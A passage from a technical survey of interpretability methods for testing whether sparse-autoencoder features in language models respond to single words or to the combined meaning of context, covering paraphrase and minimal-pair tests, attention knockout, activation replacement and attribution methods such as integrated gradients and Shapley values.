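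Paraphrase tests can be wrong in both directions. A compositional feature can stop activating because the new wording lost part of the meaning, or because the model failed to extract its meaning. A feature for a set of related words can stay active because the paraphrase replaced "afraid" with "scared". To prevent the second error, the paraphrase has to avoid every word associated with the concept, not only the feature's top tokens. Tests of whole layers apply the same idea by comparing paraphrases with sentences that have similar words but different meanings.

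### Why sparse training may favour cues

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for SAEs to learn cues. They write the model's vector during reasoning as

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait". The vector g stands for everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another, and it is spread randomly over k − 1 other directions. An SAE that knew all these directions perfectly would still have to keep its activations few and small. In the simplest version, it chooses the activations z that minimise

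‖h − Wz‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

where the columns of W are the k directions and λ sets the price of activation. Because the directions are orthogonal, the solution treats each one separately: it reduces the size of each coordinate by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that.

The cue therefore keeps an activation of a − λ/2, if a is large enough. The varying part typically has size b/√(k − 1) in each direction, which shrinks as the number of directions grows, while the threshold stays the same. With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, the cue keeps an activation of 0.75. The SAE retains on average about 42% of the varying part's squared length if that part covers four directions, and about 0.2% if it covers 100. Ma and colleagues prove that the loss becomes exponentially more severe as k grows, and that SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest activations have a similar bias.

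The theorem depends on an assumption about what varies. It shows that sparsity favours whatever stays the same across examples, whether or not it is a word. If reasoning or fear had a stable direction, the same calculation would preserve it along with the cue. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how SAEs train.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, attribute the problem to training SAEs on individual token positions. An ordinary SAE has to reconstruct the vector at every position, so representing spelling and formatting as well as meaning reduces its error. They instead averaged the model's vectors over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and trained SAEs on the averages. The Mean-Chunk version reconstructs the average it receives, and the Cross-Chunk version predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk. In Qwen3.5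 9B, a language model judged 34.8% of a random sample of Mean-Chunk features to represent a concept that no surface rule could explain, compared with 17.2% for a token-level SAE with the same number of features and the same training text.

They then looked for a feature for each of five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, in which a writer abandons a plan and tries another. After fixing each feature and its threshold, they tested it on passages rewritten to remove either the usual cue words or the reasoning, while keeping the other. Mean-Chunk's backtracking feature detected 66% of the passages without cue words, while those from both token-level SAEs detected less than 5%.

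The comparison favours the chunk-level SAEs in one respect. Wang and colleagues chose the words to remove or keep partly from those that had activated the token-level features, and they did not build equivalent passages around words that activate Mean-Chunk. This may explain why the two token-level SAEs had combined scores of 46.6% and 25.9%, below the 50% that a detector that never activates would score. The combined score averages the detection rate without cues and the rejection rate for cues alone.

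The results also depended on the scoring method. A token-level feature normally counted as active if it passed the threshold at any one token. When Wang and colleagues instead averaged activations over 128-token chunks and reset the thresholds, one of the token-level SAEs correctly rejected 24 percentage points more of the backtracking passages with cues alone, but it also missed 31 percentage points more of the original backtracking passages.

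Even at face value, the 66% shows only independence from certain cue words. It does not establish compositional encoding, because passages about backtracking share other words, such as "blocked" and "return", and an average over a chunk is well suited to recording which words the chunk contains.

### Changing one word

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in only one place, so it offers more control than a paraphrase. A difference in activation at the changed word means little, since any lexical feature might show one. The useful measurement is at a later position where both texts have the same token. A lexical feature's activation cannot differ there, so a clear difference shows that the feature depends on context.

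The Tylenol experiment described earlier has this form. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the fear response across doses at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The colon is the same token in every version, so a word detector cannot explain the stronger response to a dangerous dose.

The pair alone does not exclude a simpler contextual explanation, which is that large numbers raise the vector whatever they count. Several variations would test this:

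- "8 g" in place of "8,000 mg" keeps the danger but makes the number small;
- "8,000 steps" keeps the number but removes the danger;
- a sentence about months of savings left reverses the relation, because a larger number is now more reassuring.

If the number affects the feature only when the drug is also present, the feature depends on the combination, which a researcher can quantify as an interaction between the two words. But the feature could still be responding to "Tylenol" and any large number nearby, as in "I took one Tylenol and then walked 8,000 steps". To rule this out, the researcher has to keep all the words and change how they relate to each other.

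Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote twelve prompts that suggest an emotion without naming it. In the prompt for fear, somebody is trying to break into the user's flat and the user's phone is almost dead. The emotion vectors generally matched the prompts written for them better than the other prompts. All twelve prompts also activated the vector for "loving", so a single vector's activation does not identify an emotion unless it is compared across prompts.

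These prompts rule out a detector for the emotion's name but not a summary of associated words, since "break into" often occurs near mentions of fear. The Tylenol pair controls for vocabulary much better, though it covers a narrower situation.

The emotion vectors could also reflect particular words because of how they were made. Each is an average over 1,200 stories on 100 different topics. The variety of topics makes it unlikely that the fear vector represents a particular kind of danger, but if the stories often use words such as "terrified", the average will include those words too. At the output, the fear vector does raise the scores of "panic" and "terror", but a feature can promote the words for an emotion and still respond to situations described without them.

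Minimal pairs can also miss a compositional feature. The model may not represent 8,000 mg as dangerous, or the feature may respond at a position the researcher did not measure. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their vectors track the emotion relevant at the current token, not any one person's state over time. A researcher should therefore compare all the positions after the change and correct for the number of comparisons.

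### Word order and negation

All the tests so far can leave open whether a feature summarises nearby words or represents what they mean together. A feature that only adds up positive and negative weights for nearby words could respond to the lock sentence and stay inactive on "not afraid", but it gives the same total for any arrangement of the same words.

The crudest test is to shuffle the words. If the activation stays the same, the feature probably summarises vocabulary, as the DNA feature described earlier seems to do. A drop is harder to interpret because shuffling also breaks up phrases such as "third time" and produces text unlike the training data, so a feature can weaken even if it doesn't represent the meaning of the sentence. The shuffle should at least keep words whole, because separating the pieces of a split word would disable even a lexical feature.

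Two grammatical sentences with the same words in a different order make a better comparison. The test should exclude a weighted sum as well as a simple one, because attention may give more weight to nearer words, and a feature that tracks a weighted sum changes with word order. The table lists what three kinds of feature should do at the last token of each sentence.

| Two versions | Simple sum of words | Sum that favours nearer words | Whether the one just mentioned is afraid |
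|---|---|---|---|
| (a) "She was afraid, not angry." (b) "She was angry, not afraid." | no difference | b higher | a higher |
| (a) "The dog frightened the child. The child was" (b) "The child frightened the dog. The child was" | no difference | a or b higher | a higher |
| (a) "The dog frightened the child. The dog was" (b) "The child frightened the dog. The dog was" | no difference | same version as with "The child was" | b higher |

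In the sentences about anger, a preference for words near the end favors the wrong meaning, because "afraid" is closer to the end in the version that denies fear. A feature that detects the phrase "not afraid" would still pass, because the two words are adjacent. Moving the negation further from "afraid", as in "Nobody in the house was afraid", makes it harder to pass this way.

The sentences about the dog and the child test whether an effect reverses. If a feature sums words weighted by their distance, swapping who frightened whom changes its activation in the same way whether the text continues with "The child was" or "The dog was", because the swap leaves the continuation unchanged. Setting low activations to zero can hide this change but cannot reverse it. If a feature represents whether the one just mentioned is afraid, the change should be in opposite directions for the two continuations.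 Sofroniew and colleagues' results for two people with different emotions also suggest a feature of this second kind.

The reversal might still come from a shortcut, with the feature responding to any repeated noun that first appeared after "frightened". Passive sentences rule this out, because in "The child was frightened by the dog" the frightened party comes before the verb. Using many different nouns and verbs prevents one unusual word from deciding the result. If each set of sentences had a 50% chance of showing the reversal, 15 or more of 20 sets would show it only about 2% of the time.

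A feature that fails to reverse may still depend on composition. It might represent that someone in the scene is afraid, but not who. Someone is afraid in both versions, so the feature should be active in both, and only the sentences about anger would show that it responds to meaning. The model may also be too small to represent who frightened whom, in which case none of its features could pass the test.

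None of these rewordings shows how information from the earlier words reaches the feature. To find that out, the researcher has to leave the text unchanged and block attention between chosen positions.

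## Attention knockout

Attention knockout tests whether a feature depends on the surrounding words by stopping the model from attending to them. Only attention moves information between positions, so if the feature does depend on those words, its activation should change.

### The intervention

At position r, an attention head computes a score s(r, c) for each position c that it can see. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

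w(r, c) = exp(s(r, c)) / Σₖ exp(s(r, k))

To block position c, the researcher sets s(r, c) to minus infinity before the softmax. Since exp(−∞) is zero, c gets no weight, and the head carries nothing from c to r. The other weights grow in proportion so that they still sum to 1. For example, suppose a head at "afraid" gives a weight of 0.5 to the start-of-text marker, 0.3 to "was" and 0.2 to "afraid" itself. Blocking "was" raises the other two weights to 0.71 and 0.29.

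The researcher usually does this in every head over a range of layers, lets the model compute everything else as usual, and measures the feature's activation again. Only knockouts in layers below the point in the residual stream where the feature is measured can change its activation.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to study how models complete factual statements such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word is "Apple". They took about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) completed correctly, and about as many for GPT-J. They blocked the last position from attending either to the subject ("Beats Music") or to the other words, which express the relation. Each block covered 9 of GPT-2's 48 layers or 5 of GPT-J's 28.

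Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the relation in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. Geva and colleagues concluded that the last position first takes in the relation and then uses it to extract the answer from the subject.

They also found that the subject's vector contains much more than its name by that point. For "Iron Man", the vector at the last token in layer 40 of GPT-2 gave high scores to "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject were related to it, compared with 4% for the average of its token embeddings. Most of the added information came from early MLP layers, which work at one position at a time. (*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen models, early attention layers contribute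 more than MLP layers at this position.) A feature for superheroes could therefore activate on "Iron Man" in any sentence, which makes it lexical, and still have almost no correlation with the embeddings of "Iron" and "Man".

Researchers have since applied attention knockout to other kinds of model. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) constructs an attention matrix for Mamba, an architecture that normally doesn't compute one, and applies the method to that. *Map the Flow* (2025) uses the method on models that answer questions about videos, and measures the relative change in the answer's probability. A researcher studying a feature can measure the feature's activation instead of the answer's probability.

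### Leaving only the token

The most direct design blocks every other position in all layers below the feature, so that only the token itself remains. The researcher then reports the fraction of activation retained:

retained fraction = activation with blocking / activation without blocking

In an SAE, the function σ can make this fraction misleading. Suppose the dot product of the residual stream with the encoder vector is 5 and the shift bᵢ is −3, so the activation is 2. If the context supplies half of the dot product, blocking leaves 2.5 − 3, which σ sets to zero. The retained fraction is then 0, although half of the dot product remains, so the value before σ is worth reporting too. A probe's output has no natural zero, so the researcher can subtract the average output over control words before computing the fraction, using separate averages for the runs with and without blocking.

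If the opening marker stays visible, this design is almost the same as giving the model only the marker and the word. In both cases, the vector at the word depends only on the word, the marker and their positions. Blocking is more informative than a one-word text when it covers only some positions or layers.

A high retained fraction shows that the token alone is enough to activate the feature. The feature could still be compositional, because a feature that represents whether someone is afraid might respond to "afraid" alone and need context only to cancel that response. A low retained fraction shows that the feature depends on other positions, but not which information it uses from them.

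### Blocking only the concept word

A second design blocks attention only to the concept word and measures the feature at a later position, such as the full stop after "She was afraid". If the activation disappears, it depended on "afraid". This may be only because an attention head copied the word's vector to the full stop, where a word detector responded to the copy. In that case, the feature counts as contextual at that position even though the model has not combined the meanings of several words. If the activation survives, the other words are enough to support it.

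The block has to apply to every position after the concept word, because later tokens can take in the word's content and pass it on. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes this problem in models that answer questions about images. When its knockout stops only the final position from attending to the question, the model still answers, because the punctuation and other tokens after the question have already taken in the question's content. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) measures such routes separately in models that process sound, by blocking attention from the prompt to the audio, from the answer to the audio, and from the answer to the prompt.

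The range of layers matters for the same reason. Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at once because, as they acknowledge, information may have moved before the first blocked layer. Blocking the relation in only one layer of GPT-2 at a time hardly changed the answer's probability.

A drop in activation is easier to interpret when compared with a control. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) tests whether certain heads connect a cultural item with its associated identity. It blocks attention from that identity to the item and, as a control, from an unrelated identity to the same item. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) similarly compares ten kinds of connection within the same layers. For the fear feature, the control could be a neutral word at a similar distance that receives about as much attention as "afraid".

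### Restoring attention layer by layer

To find where context enters, a researcher can block attention in every layer, then restore it in one or two layers at a time. He, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this design on Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*. They stopped the rest of the prompt from attending to a name that the model had to repeat. In two of their five prompt templates, the model then often gave a wrong name or none. Restoring attention in any one of three pairs of layers (5–6, 12–13 or 19–20) substantially increased the share of exact copies in both templates. There may therefore be no single layer where context enters.

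In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) looked for the layer after which the context no longer matters. In the question "What is the capital of Italy?", they replaced the vector for "Italy" with the one for "France" from another prompt. When they did this in the first two thirds of the layers, the models answered "Paris". When they did it in the last third, the models still answered "Rome", because later positions had already received the information about Italy. A researcher who blocked attention only in those last layers could wrongly conclude that the answer did not depend on "Italy". The pattern did not hold for simple sums, where skipping attention in the upper layers reduced accuracy to chance.

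Restoring attention shows when information arrives but not when the model combines it. For example, information about "not" could reach the position of "afraid" in layer 2, but the model might not use it until the MLP in layer 10.

### What has to stay visible

If the tokenizer splits "apprehension" and the researcher blocks attention to every other position, only the last piece remains, so even a purely lexical feature for the word would stop activating. Busigin and Pinter measured how much more a split word depends on the preceding position than an ordinary word does. Copying the output of one early attention layer between runs closed 50.8% of the gap for split words, but only 6.2% for pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat".

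In words of three or more pieces, the middle pieces pass information on to the last one, so every piece must be able to attend to those before it. No piece may attend to other words, or the first piece could bring in the context that the researcher wants to exclude. Busigin and Pinter also offer a check on whether the model has assembled the word. A single direction in the early layers predicts this with an AUROC of 0.97 in natural text (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance).

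The first position usually has to stay visible too, because models attend to it heavily. In GPT-2 Medium it receives 52% of all attention, according to *From Attention to Activation* (2024). Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that this attention keeps the model from mixing the positions too much. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vector, which a head copies when it attends there, is unusually short. A head can therefore attend to the first token without adding much to the residual stream.

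If the researcher blocks the first position, its attention weight moves to the positions that are still visible. In the example with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking only "was" raises the weight on "afraid" from 0.2 to 0.29. Blocking the marker as well raises it to 1, so the head writes five times as much from that word as usual.

Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first position often lowered the answer's probability considerably, whatever token was there. Leaving it visible did not change the order of events, but it reduced the largest drop from blocking the subject from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation shrank from about 20% to less than 5%.

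Leaving the first position visible is safe if it holds the opening marker. The marker cannot attend to anything after it, so its vector is the same in every text, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out. Without the marker, the first word of the text, such as "She", stays visible, so the researcher should add the marker if the tokenizer doesn't.

### The "fear" feature with attention blocked

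The activations in this table are invented. When the researcher blocks a word, no later position can attend to it in any layer below the feature. The opening marker is never blocked.

| Sentence | Measured at | Nothing blocked | Only the token and marker visible | One word blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She was afraid." | "afraid" | 6.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 without "was" |
| "She was afraid." | full stop | 5.0 | 0 | 0.4 without "afraid" |
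| "There is nothing to fear." | "fear" | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.9 without "nothing" |
| "She checked the lock a third time." | "time" | 3.2 | 0 | 1.1 without "lock", 0.9 without "third", 3.1 without "She" |

At "afraid", the feature retains 80% of its activation when the model can attend only to that token and the marker. From this test alone, a researcher would probably call the feature lexical. At the full stop, the feature retains 8% of its activation when the model can't attend to "afraid", so nearly all of its activation there depends on that word. Copying from "afraid" would be enough to explain this.

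In the second sentence, blocking the context raises the activation from 0.5 to 4.5. "Fear" alone would activate the feature, but the rest of the sentence, mainly "nothing", suppresses it. A retained fraction of 9 is hard to interpret, so the difference of 4.0 is a better measure here. The result rules out a plain word detector but not a weighted sum of nearby words.

In the sentence about the lock, "time" alone does not activate the feature. Blocking "lock" removes 2.1 and blocking "third" removes 2.3, which together exceed the whole activation of 3.2. The two words may seem to matter only in combination. But the same numbers arise if "lock" adds 2.1, "third" adds 2.3 and the SAE's shift subtracts 1.2:

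- with both words visible, 2.1 + 2.3 − 1.2 = 3.2;
- without "lock", 2.3 − 1.2 = 1.1;
- without "third", 2.1 − 1.2 = 0.9.

If the effects of the two words add up, blocking both should give −1.2 before σ is applied, and a clearly different value would suggest an interaction. A researcher who found an interaction would still need the word-order tests.

### Shifting weights and missing guidance

Blocking attention to one word increases the weights on the others, so blocking one of two similar words may have no effect. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three positions that have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1, and it stays 1 when the first position is blocked because that position's weight moves to the second. The output changes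 only when both are blocked. In "She was scared and afraid", a researcher should therefore block the two fear words together as well as separately.

He, Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the weight to zero after the softmax, which leaves the other weights unchanged. In the example with three positions, the output falls from 1 to 0.5. But the weights no longer add up to 1, so the head can write a shorter vector than it would in any normal run. A result that holds with both methods is more likely to reflect the blocked word rather than the change in weights.

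He, Liu and colleagues also criticise knockout experiments for not separating two roles of a context word, which may supply information itself or guide attention to another word that does. In the two templates with the most wrong names, stopping the other words from attending to the name also sharply reduced the final position's attention to it. When the researchers restored that attention to its original level, almost all answers again referred to the right person. When the final position could instead attend to the other words but not to the name, almost every answer was wrong. The other words had therefore guided attention to the name without storing it.

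However, the model recovered more names from the context alone when the prompt added a fitting description, such as "a physicist" after "Einstein". Most answers were still wrong.

If blocking "was" weakens the fear feature, the cause could likewise be a change in attention to "afraid". The researcher can check this by restoring the original attention weight on "afraid" while keeping "was" blocked. If the feature's activation returns, blocking "was" had weakened it mainly by changing the attention to "afraid".

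### Compensation by later components

Other parts of the model may also compensate for what the researcher removes. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the outputs of single attention heads in several models, including Pythia 1B on a million tokens of text. The score of the correct next token often fell by less than the head had directly contributed. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the score and replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. This compensation varied greatly from token to token.

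Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the compensation to normalisation. Removing an output tends to shorten the vector in the residual stream, so normalisation divides by a smaller length and amplifies everything else in the vector. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% in models classifying statements as true or false. In their account, most of what looks like compensation comes from components that already oppose the removed signal in a normal run and oppose it less when it weakens. Of the 81 later directions they tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change in the signal, and 52 of these opposed it.

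Suppose context adds 3 to the fear feature and an opposing component subtracts 2 in response. Blocking the context then lowers the activation by only 1. This correctly measures the feature's overall dependence on context, but it greatly understates how much contextual information the model brings in.

Compensation is a bigger problem when the researcher blocks only some layers, because a head in a later layer can still attend to the same word. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for such backups by removing the main components and then measuring how much more the others matter. For the fear feature, the researcher could block layers 3 to 6, then test whether blocking layers 7 to 10 has a larger effect than it does when layers 3 to 6 are left unblocked. Blocking every layer below the feature leaves no later head to act as a backup, though MLP layers and normalisation can still respond.

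### Vectors outside their usual range

An intervention can also create vectors that the model never produces on real text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose every vector the model normally produces lies within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre.

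Grant and colleagues found such departures with three common methods, including replacing a vector with its SAE reconstruction. A departure is harmless if the direction in which the vector moved has no effect on later layers. It is misleading if it activates parts of the model that are inactive on normal text, since those parts can produce the expected result through a different mechanism.

Their experiments did not include attention knockout, but it carries a similar risk. If a word can attend only to itself and the marker, its state is at least close to that of a one-word text. But no text produces the state of a word that can attend to its context only in layers 7 to 10. One way to check for this problem is to compare the SAE's reconstruction error and number of active features with their usual values. If either differs sharply, the fear feature's activation is unreliable too.

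### Replacing activations instead of blocking

The researcher can also leave the attention weights unchanged and replace a position's value vectors. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* compares several replacements for a model component's output, which can also be used for value vectors: zero, the average over many texts, the output on an unrelated text, the output on a matched text, or a constant chosen to disturb the model as little as possible.

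Setting a component's activation to zero can change it too much, even though zero seems the most neutral choice. Suppose the activation is 6 when the text says that someone is afraid and 2 when it says that they are calm. Replacing 6 with 2 removes exactly the difference between the two texts, while replacing it with 0 makes a change 1.5 times as large. Ahmad and colleagues argue that zero, the average and the output on another text are all arbitrary points on such a scale, and that researchers should measure several points instead. Between the values for the two texts, most of the responses they measured were nearly linear.

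Setting a head's output to zero also disturbs normalisation more than replacing it with the average or with outputs from other texts. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia 160M on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. Normalisation amplified the rest of the residual stream on all of these tokens when they set the head's output to zero, on 98.75% when they used the average, and on 90.66% when they used outputs from other texts.

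Averaging vectors across texts keeps what a position contributes in most texts and removes what is particular to this one. But the average of two very different kinds of vector may resemble neither. A vector from another text is one the model actually produces, but it can bring in unrelated content. For example, a vector from a horror story may make the fear feature more active, so the researcher has to average the results over many texts.

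A matched text avoids most of these problems. For "There is nothing to fear", the researcher can take the value vectors from the same position in "There is something to fear" and supply them wherever a later position attends to "nothing". The change is small, which matters because such estimates contain interaction effects that grow with the distance between the original and replacement activations, according to a finding cited in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). If the fear feature becomes active, the difference between "nothing" and "something" controls it. Unlike blocking attention to "nothing", however, the replacement cannot reveal the influence of anything the two words have in common.

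## Attributing a feature's activation to input tokens

Attention knockout shows whether a feature depends on a given word. Attribution methods divide the feature's activation at one position among all the tokens up to that point. For the fear feature at the end of "She checked the lock a third time", the shares might be 1.7 for "third", 1.5 for "lock" and zero for the other words. Researchers compute these shares in several ways, which can give different results even for a two-word text.

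### Leaving out one word

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes a word, runs the model again and records the drop:

share of word i = f(text) − f(text without word i)

Here f is the feature's activation at the chosen position. A text of 20 words takes 21 runs. Deleting a word shifts the later ones and may break the grammar, so a researcher may instead replace the word with a neutral one, or replace its embedding with the average embedding. The shares depend on this choice.

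The shares also don't have to add up to the activation. Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 after "She was scared and afraid", and keeps it as long as either fear word remains. Removing just one of them changes nothing, so each gets a share of zero. If the feature instead needs both words, removing either one lowers the activation to zero, so each gets a share of 5 and the shares add up to 10.

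### Gradient times input

A method that needs less compute uses the gradient, which measures how fast the activation changes as each number in a token's embedding changes. If gᵢ is the gradient with respect to the embedding vᵢ, the token's share is gᵢ · vᵢ. One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give every token's share.

The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so it can miss a cause whose effect has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, and attributes none of the rise to x. An SAE feature is also flat wherever σ sets it to zero, so to find out why the fear feature doesn't activate on "There is nothing to fear",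 a researcher has to take the gradient of its value before σ.

### The link with the correlation test

For an SAE applied directly to the token embeddings, the value before σ is v · e + b, where e is the feature's encoder vector. Its gradient with respect to v is e, so gradient times input is e · v, the encoder–embedding score from the correlation test.

In a deeper layer, the model has changed the token's vector before the feature reads it. A small change δ in the embedding changes the vector at the feature's position by Jδ, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives (the Jacobian). The feature's value changes by

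e · Jδ = (Jᵀe) · δ

so the gradient is Jᵀe. This is the encoder vector carried back through the network into the coordinates of the embeddings. In the earlier rotation example, J is the rotation R and the feature's encoder vector is Rv. The gradient is RᵀRv = v, which has a cosine of 1 with the word's embedding, whereas the raw cosine was zero. The gradient also covers words at other positions, because J includes what attention moves between them.

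Normalisation can spoil this correction. Most current models rescale a vector to a standard length before a layer processes it, so making an embedding longer hardly changes the first layer's output. If a feature depends only on the first layer's output for a word, its gradient is at right angles to that word's embedding, and the word's share is close to zero even if the feature detects the word perfectly. Treating the scaling factor as a constant when computing the gradient avoids this.

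The correction also holds only near the input where the researcher computed it. The first MLP layer can work much like a lookup table, and the embeddings of different words are usually far apart, so the gradient at "afraid" may be a poor guide to how the feature responds to "scared". A researcher can measure that response directly by running the model on "scared".

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the real one. With v for all the embeddings of the text together and v′ for those of the baseline, token i gets

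IGᵢ = (vᵢ − vᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(v′ + α(v − v′)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real text. In the example that levels off, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average of 0.5, times the distance of 2, gives x the full credit of 1.

The shares add up to f(v) − f(v′), a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the right total, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the total and adding steps if it is too far off.

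Completeness is a weak guarantee, because a method that assigned the whole difference to the first word of every text would satisfy it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods with this property trivially pass any evaluation that checks only the sum of the attributions.

The choice of baseline matters more. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend setting every embedding to zero, arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors. They tested this on a question classifier and a translation system, both older than today's language models. In a model that normalises its vectors, the first layer receives almost the same input when embeddings are at 10% of their length as when they are at full length. Much of the change in activation can therefore happen very close to the baseline, where few of the steps fall. A neutral sentence of the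 same length, such as "She was seated" for "She was afraid", is a more natural baseline, but the shares then account only for the difference in activation between the two sentences.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's joint gains among its members. To apply them to a text, the researcher removes all the words, adds them back one at a time, and records how much each one changes the activation. A word's Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders. The values also add up to the difference in activation between the full text and the text with all its words removed. Two words get equal values if they have the same effect whichever other words are present.

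Calculating exact Shapley values requires the feature's activation on every subset of the words, which takes 1,048,576 runs for a 20-word text. Sampling 200 orders in which to add the words reduces this to about 4,000 runs. Most of the subsets are fragments such as "She lock third", and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that inputs so unlike the training data distort the result.

Two methods can satisfy completeness and still disagree. Take f = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole increase to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. Shapley values give each input half, because f increases only once both inputs have changed from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result somewhat subjective. They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method in its class with certain desirable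 properties, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer four other sets of conditions that single out integrated gradients.

### "Not happy"

Suppose a happiness feature has these invented activations:

| Words present | Activation |
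|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "not" | 0 |
| "happy" | 6 |
| "not happy" | 1 |

"Happy" adds 6 to the activation when it comes first and 1 when it comes after "not", so its Shapley value is the average, 3.5. "Not" adds 0 when it comes first and −5 when it comes second, so its value is −2.5. The two values add up to the activation of 1.

The gradient methods need values between the four cases. If n and h run from 0 (word absent) to 1 (word present), the simplest function that fits is 6h − 5nh.

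| Method | "not" | "happy" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −5 | 1 | −4 |
| Gradient times input | −5 | 1 | −4 |
| Integrated gradients | −2.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Shapley values | −2.5 | 3.5 | 1 |

None of these shares reveals whether the two words combine. A feature that simply added 3.5 for "happy" and −2.5 for "not" would have the same Shapley values. The quantity that separates the two cases is the interaction, which for words a and b is

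f(ab) − f(a) − f(b) + f(neither)

The interaction between the two words is zero if their combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects. Here it is 1 − 0 − 6 + 0 = −5. The Shapley values split the interaction equally, so each word gets its effect alone minus 2.5.

A researcher should compute the interaction before σ, because σ can create an interaction that wasn't there before. For example, a weighted sum with +6 for "happy" and −5 for "not" gives 0 with neither word, −5 with "not" alone, 6 with "happy" alone and 1 with both. σ turns the −5 into 0, which gives the activations in the example. Before σ, the interaction is 1 + 5 − 6 + 0 = 0, so the feature only adds the words' weights. If the value before σ is also 0 with "not" alone, the interaction of −5 is already present before σ.

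For the same reason, attribution spread over many words is not evidence of composition. If a feature adds 0.5 for each of ten words associated with burglary, its activation of 5 is spread evenly over ten tokens, with no interactions between them. Concentrated attribution also does not prove that composition is absent. In "She was afraid", nearly all the credit may go to "afraid" even if adding "not" would have cancelled that word's effect.

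A real interaction doesn't have to involve meaning, either. The feature that stays at 5 when either "scared" or "afraid" is present has an interaction of 5 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −5, the same as "not happy", but only because the two words are redundant. A feature for "Libertarian" has a large interaction between "Libert" and "arian" but is lexical. When two words interact, the researcher can keep both but change how they relate, as in "happy, not sad", and see whether the interaction changes.

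In a longer text, the researcher can leave out each word and each pair of words in turn while keeping the rest. For 20 words, this takes 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 runs, including one on the full text. This method still misses combinations that need three words, and a pair's interaction may depend on the rest of the sentence.

### Attribution graphs

The methods so far relate input words to the feature without describing the steps in between. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traces those steps with a cross-layer transcoder. Like an SAE, it has a large dictionary of features, few of which are active at once, but it reconstructs the outputs of the MLP layers instead of the residual stream. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.

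For a given prompt, the researchers replace the MLP layers with these features. They fix the attention weights and normalisation scaling factors at their values from the model's ordinary run, and add error terms for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. The result reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly, and the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. An attribution graph draws these effects as arrows between token embeddings, active features, error terms and possible next tokens. A feature's value before its threshold is the sum of the effects shown by the arrows into it. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes such graphs for models that already have transcoders.

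The arrow from a token embedding to a feature has the weight v · Jᵀe, as in the gradient method, but J now includes only the paths through attention and the residual stream. If the paths through attention are left out, this weight is the encoder–embedding score up to a scaling factor, so a weak direct arrow adds little to a null result. The word may still influence the feature through earlier features. A lexical feature in a deep layer would typically have strong arrows from early features that detect the same word.

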